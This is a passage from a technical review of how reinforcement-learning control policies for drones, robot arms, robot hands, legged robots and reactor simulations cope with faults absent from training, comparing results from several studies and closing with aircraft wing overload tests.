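Estimates with lower variance therefore count for more. If one transition suggests 0.2 with a variance of 1 and another suggests 0.8 with a variance of 0.25, the combined estimate is 0.68 with a variance of 0.2. The encoder has no label showing which rotor is weak. Training made its six numbers useful for predicting the drone's next change of position and its next reward, and another term in the objective kept the numbers from being the same for every task.

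The six numbers presumably change smoothly as a rotor weakens, so a 60% loss continues a trend that the policy learned from losses of 10 to 50%. That would explain a success slightly beyond the training range, but it is no reason to expect success at much larger losses. A rotor that weakens in mid-flight may also be harder to handle, because the record would for a while mix transitions from before and after the fault, and the formula ignores their order.

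The same method extrapolated well for mass. On the course with one sharp turn, the adaptive policy took 2.13 seconds with a 550 g drone, 10% heavier than any in training. A specialist trained on that mass took 2.12 seconds, and the randomised policy took 3.07 seconds.

Few studies raise the severity until the policy fails, but *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, by Montana, Jacobs and colleagues, does. They simulated a simplified submarine reactor whose pumps have failed, so that the coolant circulates only because hot water rises. The policy switches eight heaters, which stand in for the reactor's heat, and has to keep as many on as possible without exceeding a temperature limit while the submarine tilts. During training, an algorithm altered the temperature readings by up to 1 K in whichever direction made the policy's choice of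 action least certain, a method related to minimax training.

With errors of 4 K, the trained policy still kept the temperature below the limit after the initial transient. With larger errors the temperature exceeded the limit, and the reward fell gradually, though more slowly than for a policy trained without errors. Judged by the temperature after the transient, the policy has a safety surplus of at least 3 K, but including the transient might give a smaller surplus. The policy reduced heating near the limit in fewer states than the policy trained without errors or one trained with random errors, so its robustness did not come from running the loop cooler.

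### A new time pattern

Marquis and Farhood (2026), in *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to fly a small simulated aeroplane along a path in wind. In some training flights, the rudder or one of the ailerons (the wing surfaces that roll the aeroplane) stuck at 0, 25 or 50% of its full deflection in either direction for the rest of the flight. In the held-out test, the surface instead fluttered for one to ten seconds, jumping to a new position every 0.2 to 1 second.

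They compared two ways of using information about the fault. In the first, a plain network received six numbers describing the fault as extra inputs. In the second, a *hypernetwork*, which is a separate network, took those six numbers and adjusted the internal parameters of the main one. One version of the hypernetwork scales and shifts the signals inside the main network. Another adds a correction to the main network's weights, with a "rank" that sets how complex the correction can be. The table shows the greatest distance from the path in each flight, averaged over the flights with a rudder fault.

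| Policy | Stuck rudder | Fluttering rudder |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 11.6 m | 79.4 m |
| Hypernetwork, scaling and shifting | 9.6 m | 18.7 m |
| Hypernetwork, rank 64 | 9.7 m | 20.1 m |
| Hypernetwork, rank 32 | 14.0 m | 21.7 m |
| Hypernetwork, rank 16 | 14.9 m | 31.1 m |
| Hypernetwork, rank 8 | 13.1 m | 60.7 m |

The plain network did better than three of the hypernetworks on the kind of fault it had trained on, but worse than all five on flutter. Its worst flight strayed 160 m from the path, compared with less than 30 m for the scaling and rank-64 versions. Training flights ended early if the aeroplane was more than 25 m off the path, so the plain network was also in positions it had never encountered. An unfamiliar fault can thus push a machine into unfamiliar states, which makes recovery harder. In an example flight, however, the plain network returned to the path once the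 rudder worked again.

Hypernetworks were not reliably better. A version with rank 48 strayed more than 150 m during flutter, although ranks 32 and 64 both did well. The scaling version depended on also adjusting the network that estimates returns during training, and without that adjustment its error during flutter rose to 43.7 m.

Flutter is also less new to the policies than it seems, because at any moment a fluttering rudder is a rudder stuck in one position. That position was usually within the trained range, although it sometimes reached 70% of full deflection. The simulator gave the policies the rudder's position at every step, so the test measures whether a policy responds well to a fault that keeps changing. A policy that had to estimate the position from the aeroplane's motion might not finish before the rudder moved again.

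### A new location and a new kind of fault

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movement commands for a robot. Such models learn from robots in working order, so they may keep sending the usual commands after a joint fails. In *CAPABLE*, Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues (2026) left such a model unchanged and trained a small second policy to correct its commands to a simulated seven-joint arm. Each correction was at most a tenth of the largest possible command.

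Four of the arm's joints sometimes locked during training, but the third joint never did. The tests covered 28 household-style tasks, such as putting an object in a drawer, with 300 episodes per task and condition, and three training runs. The most important comparison is between two ways of processing the last 16 steps of commands and movements. One uses a single encoder for the whole arm, while CAPABLE applies the same small encoder to each joint separately and then combines the results. Both versions have almost the same number of parameters.

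| Correction | Intact arm | Trained locks | Third joint locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4% | 41.6% | 24.8% |
| Conventional method that shifts motion to responsive joints | 81.6% | 61.3% | 32.9% |
| Learned, without history | 90.6% | 68.4% | 39.4% |
| Learned, one encoder for the whole arm | 88.1% | 73.8% | 41.9% |
| Learned, same encoder for every joint (CAPABLE) | 90.8% | 86.7% | 59.3% |

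The shared encoder helps because any locked joint shows much the same pattern, staying still when the controller commands it to move. An encoder trained on this pattern in the first joint can recognise it in the third. With a separate encoder for each joint, success on the held-out lock fell to 45.8%. CAPABLE also receives the arm's Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small movement of each joint would move the hand from the arm's current posture, so it doesn't have to learn from faults how the third joint normally moves the hand.

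The drop from 86.7% to 59.3% overstates the effect of novelty, because Khoshnazar and colleagues included a trained lock in the test only if the uncorrected model sometimes succeeded with it, but did not apply this filter to the third joint. On 16 of the 28 tasks, the uncorrected model never succeeded with the third joint locked.

They repeated the experiment on eight tasks, holding out each of six joints in turn. CAPABLE did better than the single encoder for every joint, with an average success rate of 67.0% against 42.4%. Its success rate ranged from 48.2% to 88.1% depending on the joint, so a result for one held-out joint does not reliably predict results for the others.

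The share of faults in training also affected success. Intact arms originally made up 10% of the training data. Sampling evenly from every pairing of task and condition raised their share to about 38%, which increased success on the intact arm to 92.3% but reduced success on the held-out lock to 46.4%.

A harder test combined the new location with new kinds of fault, again without retraining. The table averages the results over three severities of each fault in the third joint.

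| Fault in the third joint | No correction | One encoder for the arm | CAPABLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance that grows with speed | 45.8% | 55.6% | 67.8% |
| Friction | 40.6% | 51.8% | 64.2% |
| Lock that begins partway through the task | 50.4% | 61.5% | 72.4% |
| Weak motor | 44.2% | 64.1% | 62.3% |
| Restricted range of movement | 32.7% | 54.7% | 48.2% |

CAPABLE's advantage over the single encoder disappeared for the last two faults. Khoshnazar and colleagues explain that the other three faults suppress movement much as a lock does. A weak motor still carries out part of each command, and a joint with a restricted range works normally until it reaches its stop. Both corrections still raised success by at least 15 percentage points on each of these last two faults, so some of the skill carried over to less similar faults.

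### Training on every fault or on none

Training on as many faults as designers can simulate doesn't always help, even if policies cope best with faults that resemble their training. In *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026) used three standard simulated machines: the two-legged HalfCheetah, which runs in a vertical plane; the four-legged Ant; and a Humanoid. They trained an ordinary policy on each intact machine. They also trained a randomised policy, with a fault in four out of five training episodes. The faults were weak motors, delayed commands, extra mass, stiffer joints or altered ground friction.

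The table shows average returns over 30 runs at one moderate fault severity. The fault-estimating policy also trained on faults, and it receives a running estimate of fault type and severity. The last column shows results for the study's own method, which trains without faults and learns a correction during operation.

| Machine and fault | Ordinary | Randomised | Fault-estimating | Online correction |
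|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, weak motors | 3,612 | 3,093 | 7,548 | 7,239 |
| HalfCheetah, stiffer joints | 5,093 | 3,491 | 8,810 | 7,502 |
| HalfCheetah, more friction | 11,958 | 12,315 | 11,738 | 19,517 |
| Ant, weak motors | 4,542 | 5,278 | 3,128 | 5,622 |
| Ant, stiffer joints | 3,816 | 4,001 | 3,376 | 4,728 |
| Ant, more friction | 3,796 | 3,528 | 2,207 | 4,551 |
| Humanoid, weak motors | 8,168 | 11,620 | 5,754 | 13,981 |
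| Humanoid, stiffer joints | 10,108 | 12,597 | 7,790 | 15,282 |
| Humanoid, more friction | 11,099 | 14,694 | 9,265 | 19,825 |

The randomised policy did worse than the ordinary one in three of the nine cases. The difference for Ant was small compared with the variation between runs, but the HalfCheetah with stiffer joints lost almost a third of its return. The randomised policy did better in all three Humanoid cases.

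Jayasinghe and colleagues trained the randomised policy on faults drawn from the same ranges as the test faults, so its poor results are not failures to generalise. They attribute these results to the known trade-off between robustness and performance. Each type of fault also appeared in only about 16% of episodes.

The fault-estimating policy had the best result on two HalfCheetah faults but did worse than the ordinary policy in the other seven cases, even though it too had been trained on the tested ranges.

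The study's own method keeps the ordinary policy fixed. Before deployment, it records how the joints of the intact machine move through each stride. During operation, it works out the current phase of the stride and looks up where the joints should be. If e is the difference between the recorded and actual joint positions and ė is the difference in velocity, the correction's weights W change by

ΔW = η (ė + Λe) Φᵀ / (‖Φ‖ + ε),

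where Φ is a vector of features computed from the recent motion, η is the learning rate, Λ sets the weight given to position errors, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The size of the correction is capped. A monitor increases its influence only after the reward has been low for some time, and another rule blocks corrections that oppose the policy's command. The name refers to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that corrects movements.

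This method had the highest return of the four in seven of the nine cases. But under the most severe joint stiffness and friction on Ant, and under some severe faults on the Humanoid, the ordinary policy performed better without the correction. The correction pulls each joint back towards its normal motion, and a machine that is about to fall may need a different motion, just as a quadrotor with a dead rotor has to spin to stay in the air. The researchers also confined the Humanoid's motor and joint faults to the hips, knees and ankles, because similar faults in every joint made it collapse almost at once, with or without correction. Outside a simulator, the method would need some way to measure the reward during operation.

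A policy trained on an intact machine can still tolerate some faults. In *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Gavra and van Kampen (2024) trained controllers for a simulated Cessna Citation business jet without any faults, then tested them on six faults, including ice on the wings and a shifted centre of gravity. They trained one controller with ordinary reinforcement learning and another with a method that also evolves a population of 50 policies by repeatedly selecting, combining and altering the best.

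In one test, the ailerons could move only 1° in either direction, compared with 10° in training. The evolved policy normally used deflections small enough to stay within this limit, so it followed roll and sideslip commands as accurately as on the intact aircraft. Its tracking error was 45% lower than that of the ordinary policy, which commanded deflections of nearly 10°. Small deflections didn't help when the rudder jammed at 15°, because the jammed rudder kept pushing the aircraft sideways. All the controllers then had large errors, and the evolved policy's error was about 6% higher than the ordinary policy's.

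### Spare margin or online adaptation

The evolved policy had no memory and no information about the fault, so its success with the ailerons came entirely from spare margin. For policies with memory, researchers can estimate how much adaptation contributes by removing the memory.

Castan and Olivarez-Mendez (2026), in *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL*, trained a controller for a simulated platform that floats on a flat surface and is driven by eight thrusters and a spinning wheel. The platform had to reach a target and stay within 5 cm of it while up to four thrusters were weak, dead or stuck open. These faults were all in the training distribution, so the experiment shows the source of the fault tolerance but not whether it extends to other faults. During training only, the *critic*, a network that predicts returns, received information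 about which thrusters had failed.

With four failed thrusters, a policy trained on the intact platform succeeded in 4.8% of runs. A policy trained on faults but without memory reached 66.4%, and one with memory reached 70.2%. A policy given the faults as input during the test reached 82.4%. Memory added only 3.8 percentage points, so most of the tolerance came from a fixed response to errors in position and speed. Without the informed critic, even the best policy with memory succeeded in only 4.0% of runs.

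In other studies, adaptation made a much larger difference. Zhou and colleagues' randomised policy, which had no flight history beyond its last command, succeeded about 40 percentage points less often than the adaptive policy at a 60% loss. With the third joint locked, CAPABLE's correction added 34.5 points, compared with 14.6 for a correction without history. One likely reason for the contrast is that a floating platform can push the wrong way, drift and try again, whereas a drone may crash.

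A fixed response works best if the fault leaves the right reaction unchanged. In the reactor simulation, Montana and colleagues also reduced the cooling capacity of a heat exchanger during a run. The policy switched off more heaters, as it does whenever its readings rise, whatever the cause. This is the strongest case for a general safety surplus, because the same reaction would presumably work for any fault that heats the coolant. When a joint locks, however, the right reaction changes, because the other joints have to compensate.

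Even the floating platform had limited spare margin. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez found that a single faulty thruster did not cause failure at any severity, from slightly weak to completely dead or stuck fully open. The policy with memory succeeded in every one of these runs. But with four dead thrusters, it succeeded in only 52.2% of runs, while a policy given information about the faults succeeded in 80.1%. Performance depended much more on the number of faults than on the severity of any one of them, so a test programme that only increases the severity of a single fault could miss the point of failure.

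Adaptation in turn depends on how closely a new fault resembles those in training. The 60% thrust loss extended a trend seen in training, the fluttering rudder moved mostly through familiar positions, and the third joint locked in the same way as other joints had. CAPABLE lost its advantage where the resemblance was weaker. These experiments therefore give good evidence that policies can handle faults similar to those they trained on, but much less evidence about unrelated faults.

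### Faults missing from the simulator

The simulator modelled every fault that these studies held out of training. Researchers who know which faults they will test may choose a design that suits those faults. Khoshnazar and colleagues guarded against this by fixing all their settings without looking at results for the third joint. Even so, an encoder that treats all joints alike is well suited to faults that affect one joint at a time.

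Simulated faults are also simpler than real ones. A simulated lock only stops one joint, while a seized motor might also overheat or trip a safety switch. When Khoshnazar and colleagues tried CAPABLE on a physical arm, they locked the joints in software, because holding a joint by force, as a mechanical jam would, could have triggered the arm's protective reflex and stopped the arm. Neither CAPABLE nor the single encoder had encountered such a stop in training. With the software locks, CAPABLE succeeded in 24 of 30 trials and the single encoder in 13. With the third joint locked, they succeeded in 7 and 4 of 10 trials, but 10 trials are too few to establish a difference.

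None of these studies tested mistimed sensor readings, which could mislead an adaptive policy about the fault. Two held sensor errors out of training, but these affected only the values of the readings. The reactor study tested larger errors than the policy had trained on, and Gavra and van Kampen combined noisy, biased sensors with a gust of wind.

A policy can also contain dangerous behaviour that never appears in simulation. Montana and colleagues approximated their reactor policy with a decision tree, a set of if-then rules that people can read. The rules showed that the policy turns on all the heaters when one side of the loop is much hotter than the other. The simulated physics prevents such a large difference, so this behaviour never reduced the policy's reward, and the researchers consider it arguably harmless for that reason. But a blockage on one side of a real loop might produce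 that difference.

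## Experiments on physical robots

A real robot differs from its simulator in ways that nobody has listed, so a policy trained in simulation meets unfamiliar conditions even on an undamaged robot. Hardware experiments give the most direct evidence of how well a policy handles these differences. They are slow and wear out the robots, so researchers usually run few trials and often imitate faults in software instead of damaging the hardware.

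### Ranges that widen automatically

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI trained policies for a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block in its palm and to manipulate a Rubik's cube. They did all the training in simulation. Each policy controlled 20 joints and had an internal memory, which it updated 12.5 times a second.

A year earlier, OpenAI had trained a policy for the block task with domain randomisation, after months of manually adjusting the parameter ranges. The 2019 study introduced *automatic domain randomisation*, which widens the ranges when the policy performs well within them. Training starts in a single simulated environment based on measurements of the real hand, so the lower and upper limits of each physical parameter are equal at first. The algorithm picks one limit, fixes the parameter there, draws all the other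 parameters at random from their current ranges, and counts how many goals the policy achieves. Once it has 240 counts for a limit, it averages them. If the average is at least 20, the limit moves outwards by a small step, and if it is 10 or less, the limit moves back.

By the end of training on the Rubik's cube, the simulated cube's width ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 cm and gravity from 6 to 14 m/s², although gravity would not vary for the real hand. The length of a time step ranged from 0.05 to 0.13 seconds, and the simulator also delayed commands by random amounts. Unlike the quadrotor's training, this gave the policy some practice with irregular timing and delays.

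To measure how wide the ranges had become, the researchers averaged the logarithms of their widths:

H = (1/d) Σᵢ ln(φᵢᴴ − φᵢᴸ),

where d is the number of parameters, and φᵢᴸ and φᵢᴴ are the limits of parameter i. If every range doubles, H rises by 0.69. They also froze a policy trained on hand-set ranges and let the algorithm widen the ranges around it until they stopped growing. The resulting ranges were on average about 38% narrower than those of a policy that had trained with automatic ranges for the same time. Testers could use this procedure to measure how far a finished policy can go beyond its training.

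Automatic randomisation makes the worst case in training more severe without necessarily giving the policy a safety margin beyond it. The range of each randomised parameter keeps growing until the policy no longer performs well enough at the edge, so after long training the policy would have little ability to cope beyond that edge. The method helps because the real hand's friction, delays and dimensions are probably well inside the ranges.

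### Block turning on the real hand

Akkaya and colleagues tested each policy in ten trials on the real hand. A trial ended when the hand had turned the block to 50 target positions, dropped it, or spent too long on one target. The simulated tests used the manually set ranges for every policy.

| Training ranges | Training time | Mean successes, simulation | Mean successes, real hand | Median, real hand |
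|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Automatic, Small | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Automatic, Medium | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Automatic, Large | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Automatic, XL | Much longer, with more computing power | 45.0 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
| Automatic, XXL | Much longer, with more computing power | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The XXL policy, trained on the widest ranges, had a mean of 32.0, compared with 2.7 for the policy trained on hand-set ranges, but it also had far more training. The Large policy allows a fair comparison because it had the same network, settings and training time as the hand-set policy. Its mean was 13.3 (standard error 3.6), against 2.7 (standard error 1.1), so the difference is probably real, though it rests on one training run of each kind. The Small, Medium and Large policies are snapshots from a single run, so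 comparing them can't separate the effect of wider ranges from that of more training.

In simulation, the hand-set policy did slightly better than the Large policy because it was tested under the conditions it had trained on. On the real robot hand, it achieved only a fifth as many successes as the Large policy, so testing only in simulation would have led to choosing the wrong policy.

OpenAI's policy from the previous year provides an unplanned test of robustness. It averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand in 2018, but only 4.0 when the researchers ran it again. They presumed that changes they had since made to the hand caused the drop, such as adding rubber to the fingertips and changing the tendons and a wrist pulley. The hand was not broken, and some of these changes were improvements.

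Even the XXL policy was unreliable. It reached 50 successes in four trials, but four others ended after 13 or fewer.

### The Rubik's cube and the untrained handicaps

Solving a fully scrambled cube required 43 successes in a row, made up of 26 face rotations and 17 turns of the whole cube. In ten trials, the XXL policy completed the full sequence in two and at least half of it in six. One trial ended a single step short. When the hand-set and automatic policies were trained equally, for about two weeks each, the hand-set policy averaged 1.8 successes and the automatic one 3.8, and neither got halfway in any trial. Most of the improvement on this harder task came only with months of further training. In total, the cube policy practiced for about 13,000 simulated years.

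Akkaya and colleagues also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and prodded the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. None of these handicaps was in the training, but the hand still managed several rotations and turns under each of them. OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Solving Rubik’s Cube with a robot hand* (2019), describes most moves as successful, "though not at peak performance". The researchers did not quantify the results, so the loss in performance cannot be calculated.

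The handicaps were also not entirely new to the policy, because training had included similar effects with other causes. It had varied the friction of the fingers and applied random forces to the pieces of the cube, so the effects of a glove and a prod were partly familiar. Tied fingers probably differed more from the training conditions, although the simulator did mix random commands into the policy's own.

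### The broken joint

The researchers measured recovery from a broken joint only in simulation, over 10,000 runs. After the tenth and thirtieth turns of the cube, they stopped a randomly chosen joint from moving. The list of randomised parameters includes motor strength and joint range, but not a seized joint. The failure rate jumped after the break, then gradually fell as the policy adjusted. The policy's weights stayed fixed, so any adaptation was in its memory.

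Recovery was incomplete. When a joint broke midway, the policy never quite performed as well as when the joint was broken from the start, and in both cases it performed worse than with an intact hand. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the policy's memory may have become harder to change once it had adapted to an intact hand, or that the policy needed more time to learn about the fault.

Some of the fall in failures may be a selection effect. If losing an important joint makes the hand drop the cube at once, only the runs with milder breaks continue, and the failure rate falls even if the policy learns nothing. The researchers avoided this problem in their timing data by including only runs that reached 50 turns. When the joint was broken from the start, these runs still became faster during the trial, which is better evidence that the policy adapted.

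Another measurement supports the same explanation. The researchers trained a small network to predict from the policy's memory whether the block was larger or smaller than average. After 4.8 seconds of handling, the predictions were right 68% of the time for the Small policy and 83% for the XL policy, so the policies trained on wider ranges stored more information about the object.

### The dispute over the demonstration

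The project drew criticism within days. *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* (Wiltz, 2019) reports the objections of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist. Marcus objected that an existing algorithm had worked out the moves, so the network had learned to handle the cube but not to solve the puzzle. He also objected that the success rate for the hardest scrambles was only 20%, that the skill did not extend to other objects, and that the cube contained sensors. He said that the success rate without those sensors was zero. Wojciech Zaremba, OpenAI's head of robotics, replied that this was untrue and that the results without sensors were merely weaker. In the paper's ten trials that relied on cameras alone, the hand never completed the full scramble, but it completed half of it twice.

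In *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand*, Liang and Kurenkov considered the research valuable but objected to its presentation. They argued that its limits were clear in the paper but not in the blog post or video, and that each new task would need its own simulator, reward and experimental setup.

The success rate is the most important of these objections for robustness, because a hand that fails most full scrambles without any handicap is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of one. OpenAI did not continue the work for long. *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021) reported the company's withdrawal from the field in July 2021.

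### Worst-case training on a carrier robot

*Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) seems to support the opposite conclusion. The team built a wheeled carrier robot that follows a person at a distance of about a metre. One network recognises the gestures that switch following on and off. Another takes a laser scan of 541 distances and chooses one of seven movements. Both learned from labelled examples rather than by trial and error.

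*Adversarial training* replaces ordinary inputs with the worst ones an algorithm can find within a specified set. For the laser network, the researchers required that it never choose a forward movement when something was less than 20 cm ahead, whatever the rest of the scan contained. They increased the strictness in three levels and calculated a bound on the network's worst error, which let them prove when the network met the requirement. They then drove the robot through seven scenarios, such as a narrow hallway and a route around boxes.

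| Training | Scans that must rule out forward movement | Accuracy on new scans | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Level 1 | Three neighbouring beams under 20 cm, others up to 3 m | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Level 2 | One beam under 20 cm, others up to 3 m | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Level 3 | One beam under 20 cm, others up to 4 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

With only seven scenarios, the difference between seven and five could be chance, but the difference between seven and none is too large for that. At levels 1 and 2, the robot failed only when moving forward in situations close to those where the rule prohibits moving forward. The gesture network had a similar problem. It still misclassified two gestures after training to withstand changes of one brightness level (out of 256) per pixel, but it misclassified 18 after training to withstand changes of two levels.

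The ordinary network did best in every scenario, but it also had the most dangerous known flaw. The researchers found a laser scan showing a large object 10 cm ahead for which the network still chose to drive forward. The stricter networks were immune to such inputs.

Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, tried newer training methods on three robot tasks. The methods somewhat improved the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, but the loss of accuracy was still an order of magnitude larger than the gain in robustness.

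### How both results can hold

The hand's policy was not trained on the real hand, so it needed robustness even to do its ordinary job. The carrier robot's tests included no faults or hostile inputs, so they measured how much the extra robustness worsened normal performance but not its possible benefits. The stricter networks might have done better in a test with an object close ahead and a corrupted scan.

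The disturbances also differed. Random friction, size and delay produce worlds that a real hand might plausibly resemble, whereas adversarial training prepares for the most harmful input in a set, which real sensors may never produce. Akkaya and colleagues compared the two approaches within their own simulator. In one version, an opponent network learned to disturb the hand as effectively as possible. In another, they gave the opponent random weights at the start of each episode and mixed its commands with the policy's:

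a = (1 − α) × a_policy + α × a_random,

where α sets the opponent's influence. The random opponents produced policies that transferred better to other simulated conditions. A trained opponent is stronger, but the researchers believe that diversity is what helps transfer.

Memory probably matters too, because the hand's policy could adjust to the conditions it met, while the carrier's laser network processed only one scan at a time. Finally, automatic randomisation makes the task harder only while the policy performs well, whereas Lechner and colleagues fixed the requirement in advance and accepted whatever drop in performance was needed to meet it.

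These factors all changed together, so the two studies can't show which matters most. They suggest that designers should train on a wider variety of plausible conditions and check performance under ordinary conditions while doing so. Neither study shows that a policy trained this way will be safe against a rare worst-case input.

### Searching a stored repertoire

A robot can also recover without having trained on damage. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) gave a six-legged robot with 18 motors a map of about 13,000 ways of walking. The map classifies each gait by the share of time each leg spends on the ground, in steps of 25%, and stores the fastest gait found for each combination. The researchers built the map using a simulation of the intact robot, which took a workstation two weeks, according to Scientific American's *Resilient Robot Recovers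 Instinctively*.

When the robot slows down, it tries a promising gait from the map and measures the resulting speed with an onboard depth camera. A statistical model then updates the predicted speeds of that gait and similar ones, so one bad result can rule out a whole group. To choose the next gait, the robot balances high predicted speed against the value of testing a gait whose speed is uncertain. The search stops when a gait reaches more than 90% of the highest speed currently predicted for any gait in the map.

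Cully and colleagues ran 40 tests in each of six conditions. The table gives median speeds after the search, compared with a standard gait designed by hand.

| Condition | Standard gait | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| One leg without power | 0.03 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| One leg missing | 0.04 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
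| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 m/s | 0.30 m/s |

In the four damaged conditions, the robot recovered in a median of 66 seconds and eight trials. Excluding the fastest and slowest 5%, recovery times ranged from 24 to 134 seconds. The robot kept about half to three quarters of its undamaged speed. The same method let a robot arm with eight joints drop a ball into a bin under 14 kinds of damage, usually within 30 seconds.

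The method measures only whether a gait works, so it needs no diagnosis or list of faults. It succeeded with a missing leg because the map already contained gaits that hardly used that leg. The designers had not prepared the map for any particular fault, but the variety of its gaits gave the robot alternatives. If a fault ruins every stored gait, the search cannot find one that works.

Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016), in *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*, let a damaged robot continue its task among obstacles, without human help, while it searched for ways to walk. It recovered most of its walking ability. *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) instead uses an evolutionary search on a fast model of the robot's dynamics to compute a new gait after the damage. Its tests used a six-legged robot with one or two legs missing,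 and it leaves partial damage to future work.

### Memory in place of search

A policy with memory can react faster than a search because it can change its behaviour without first completing a trial. But its training must be varied enough to include something similar to the fault.

Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) give the broadest hardware demonstration of this approach in *LocoFormer*, from the robotics company Skild AI. They trained one policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels, and widely varied the robots' mass, joint limits and motor response. The policy is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and can use up to about 18 seconds of experience. During training it kept its memory after a fall, so it could learn to use one attempt to improve the next. They then ran the policy on commercial robots that were not in the training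 set and changed the robots' bodies.

| Change to the real robot | At first | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| One knee locked | Tipped forwards | Walked on three legs after 2–3 seconds |
| Lower legs cut off | Stepped in place | Walked with large thigh swings after 7–8 seconds |
| Stilts attached | Took a few unsteady steps | Walked steadily |
| Wheels locked while rolling | Wheels stopped responding | Walked, then rolled again once the wheels were free |
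| Two-legged mode without ankle motors | Fell | Walked on the third attempt and withstood pushes |

Liu and colleagues state that no robot in training had three legs or lacked lower legs, and that the stilts made the legs far longer, relative to the body, than any in training. The tests with removed legs are stronger evidence of robustness to untrained damage than the handicaps on OpenAI's hand, because cutting off the legs changes the machine permanently. The locked knee was less drastic because the researchers held it still through software, and training on robots with narrow joint limits may have helped prepare the controller for it.

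The paper gives no trial counts or success rates for the real robots. The demonstrations show that recovery is possible, but not how often it happens. Even ten successes in ten trials would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26%. The recovery time for the robot without lower legs is also uncertain, since a caption gives it as tens of seconds.

The simulated tests had far more runs, with 1,000 randomised environments for each of ten commercial designs absent from training. The policy covered on average 96% of the distance to its goal, and 98% after five seconds of practice. Specialists trained on each robot reached 99%. A policy with the same training but a simpler kind of memory covered only 37%, so varied training was not enough without a suitable network. To test extrapolation directly, the researchers also doubled the training ranges. The robots stayed upright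 longer if they had more time to adapt. Training the policy took about 500 times as much computing as training a specialist.

The main limit of learning from failure is that the machine must survive its failed attempts, which requires hardware margin or a safe way to stop. The two-legged robot failed twice before it could walk, which is acceptable for a small robot on a laboratory floor. But a drone that has to crash twice before it can fly with a damaged rotor has not recovered in any useful sense. The search used by Cully and colleagues has the same limit, because most of its trials test gaits that turn out to be inadequate.

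### Heavier robots and failed rotors

Most other recent studies of damaged legged robots train the controller for the faults they test. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) studied a 68 kg four-legged robot whose motors suddenly lose power. During training only, the network that judges the policy's performance receives data on which joints have failed. The policy must infer this from the robot's recent movements, and it can also change how often the robot steps. The researchers tested the policy on uneven ground in simulation, but only on flat ground with the real robot.

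They chose a heavy robot because most earlier experiments had used small ones. A small robot can often recover with quick, forceful steps. A heavier one has more inertia, can't step as fast and has less spare motor strength, so results from a small robot may overstate what a larger one can do with a similar policy.

*Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) also includes tests on a real four-legged robot, with some damage so severe that the robot has to drag its body. The rewards used in training depend on which legs have failed. For example, when one leg fails, the policy gets a higher reward for shifting the robot's weight onto the other three. These rewards help with the listed faults but don't directly prepare the policy for others. *FT-WBC* (2026), which studies a walking robot with an arm, adds that the arm may still be unable to reach its target even when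 the policy keeps the robot on its feet.

The most demanding recent drone flights with a failed rotor used a conventional controller, not a learned one. *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025) describes a quadrotor that flew autonomously through cluttered rooms and an unfamiliar forest after a propeller came loose or a motor stopped. Its designers had planned for this fault in both the software and the airframe. A detector identifies the failure, a controller predicts the drone's motion from a model that includes the motors, and a planner accounts for the failure when choosing a path. Four plates added to the airframe resist the drone's spin so that the laser scanner can still map the surroundings.

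## How engineering test programmes probe for unmodelled faults

The designers of the drone that flew through a forest with a missing propeller had planned for that loss and could test for it by removing a propeller. Engineers can't do this for faults they haven't thought of, so they use tests that don't need a complete list of faults, such as loading a machine until a part breaks or having an algorithm search for events that make it fail. These tests still miss some faults, so many designs also include a second controller that can take over.

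### Loading a structure until it breaks

In an overload test, engineers mount an airframe in a rig, bend it with jacks or pulleys and raise the load in steps while instruments record the strain. FlightGlobal describes such a test on a 15-metre section of wing structure for the Boeing 787. Boeing raised the load in steps of 10% to the limit load and on to 130% of it, then steadily until the structure failed. To pass, a complete airframe must hold 1.5 times the limit load for at least three seconds.

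The Airbus A380's test wing broke just short of its target of 1.5 times the limit load. It had bent by 7.4 metres when it failed between the inboard and outboard engines, at between 1.45 and 1.5 times the limit load. According to FlightGlobal's *Airbus A380 test wing breaks just below ultimate load target*, Airbus's computer model had predicted no margin beyond 1.5, because the company had worked hard to save weight. Airbus therefore took the break as evidence that the model was accurate to within 3%. It planned to use the recalibrated model to show that production wings, which had a refined structure, were strong enough. Airbus would have learned less about its model if the wing had reached 1.5 intact and the test had stopped there.

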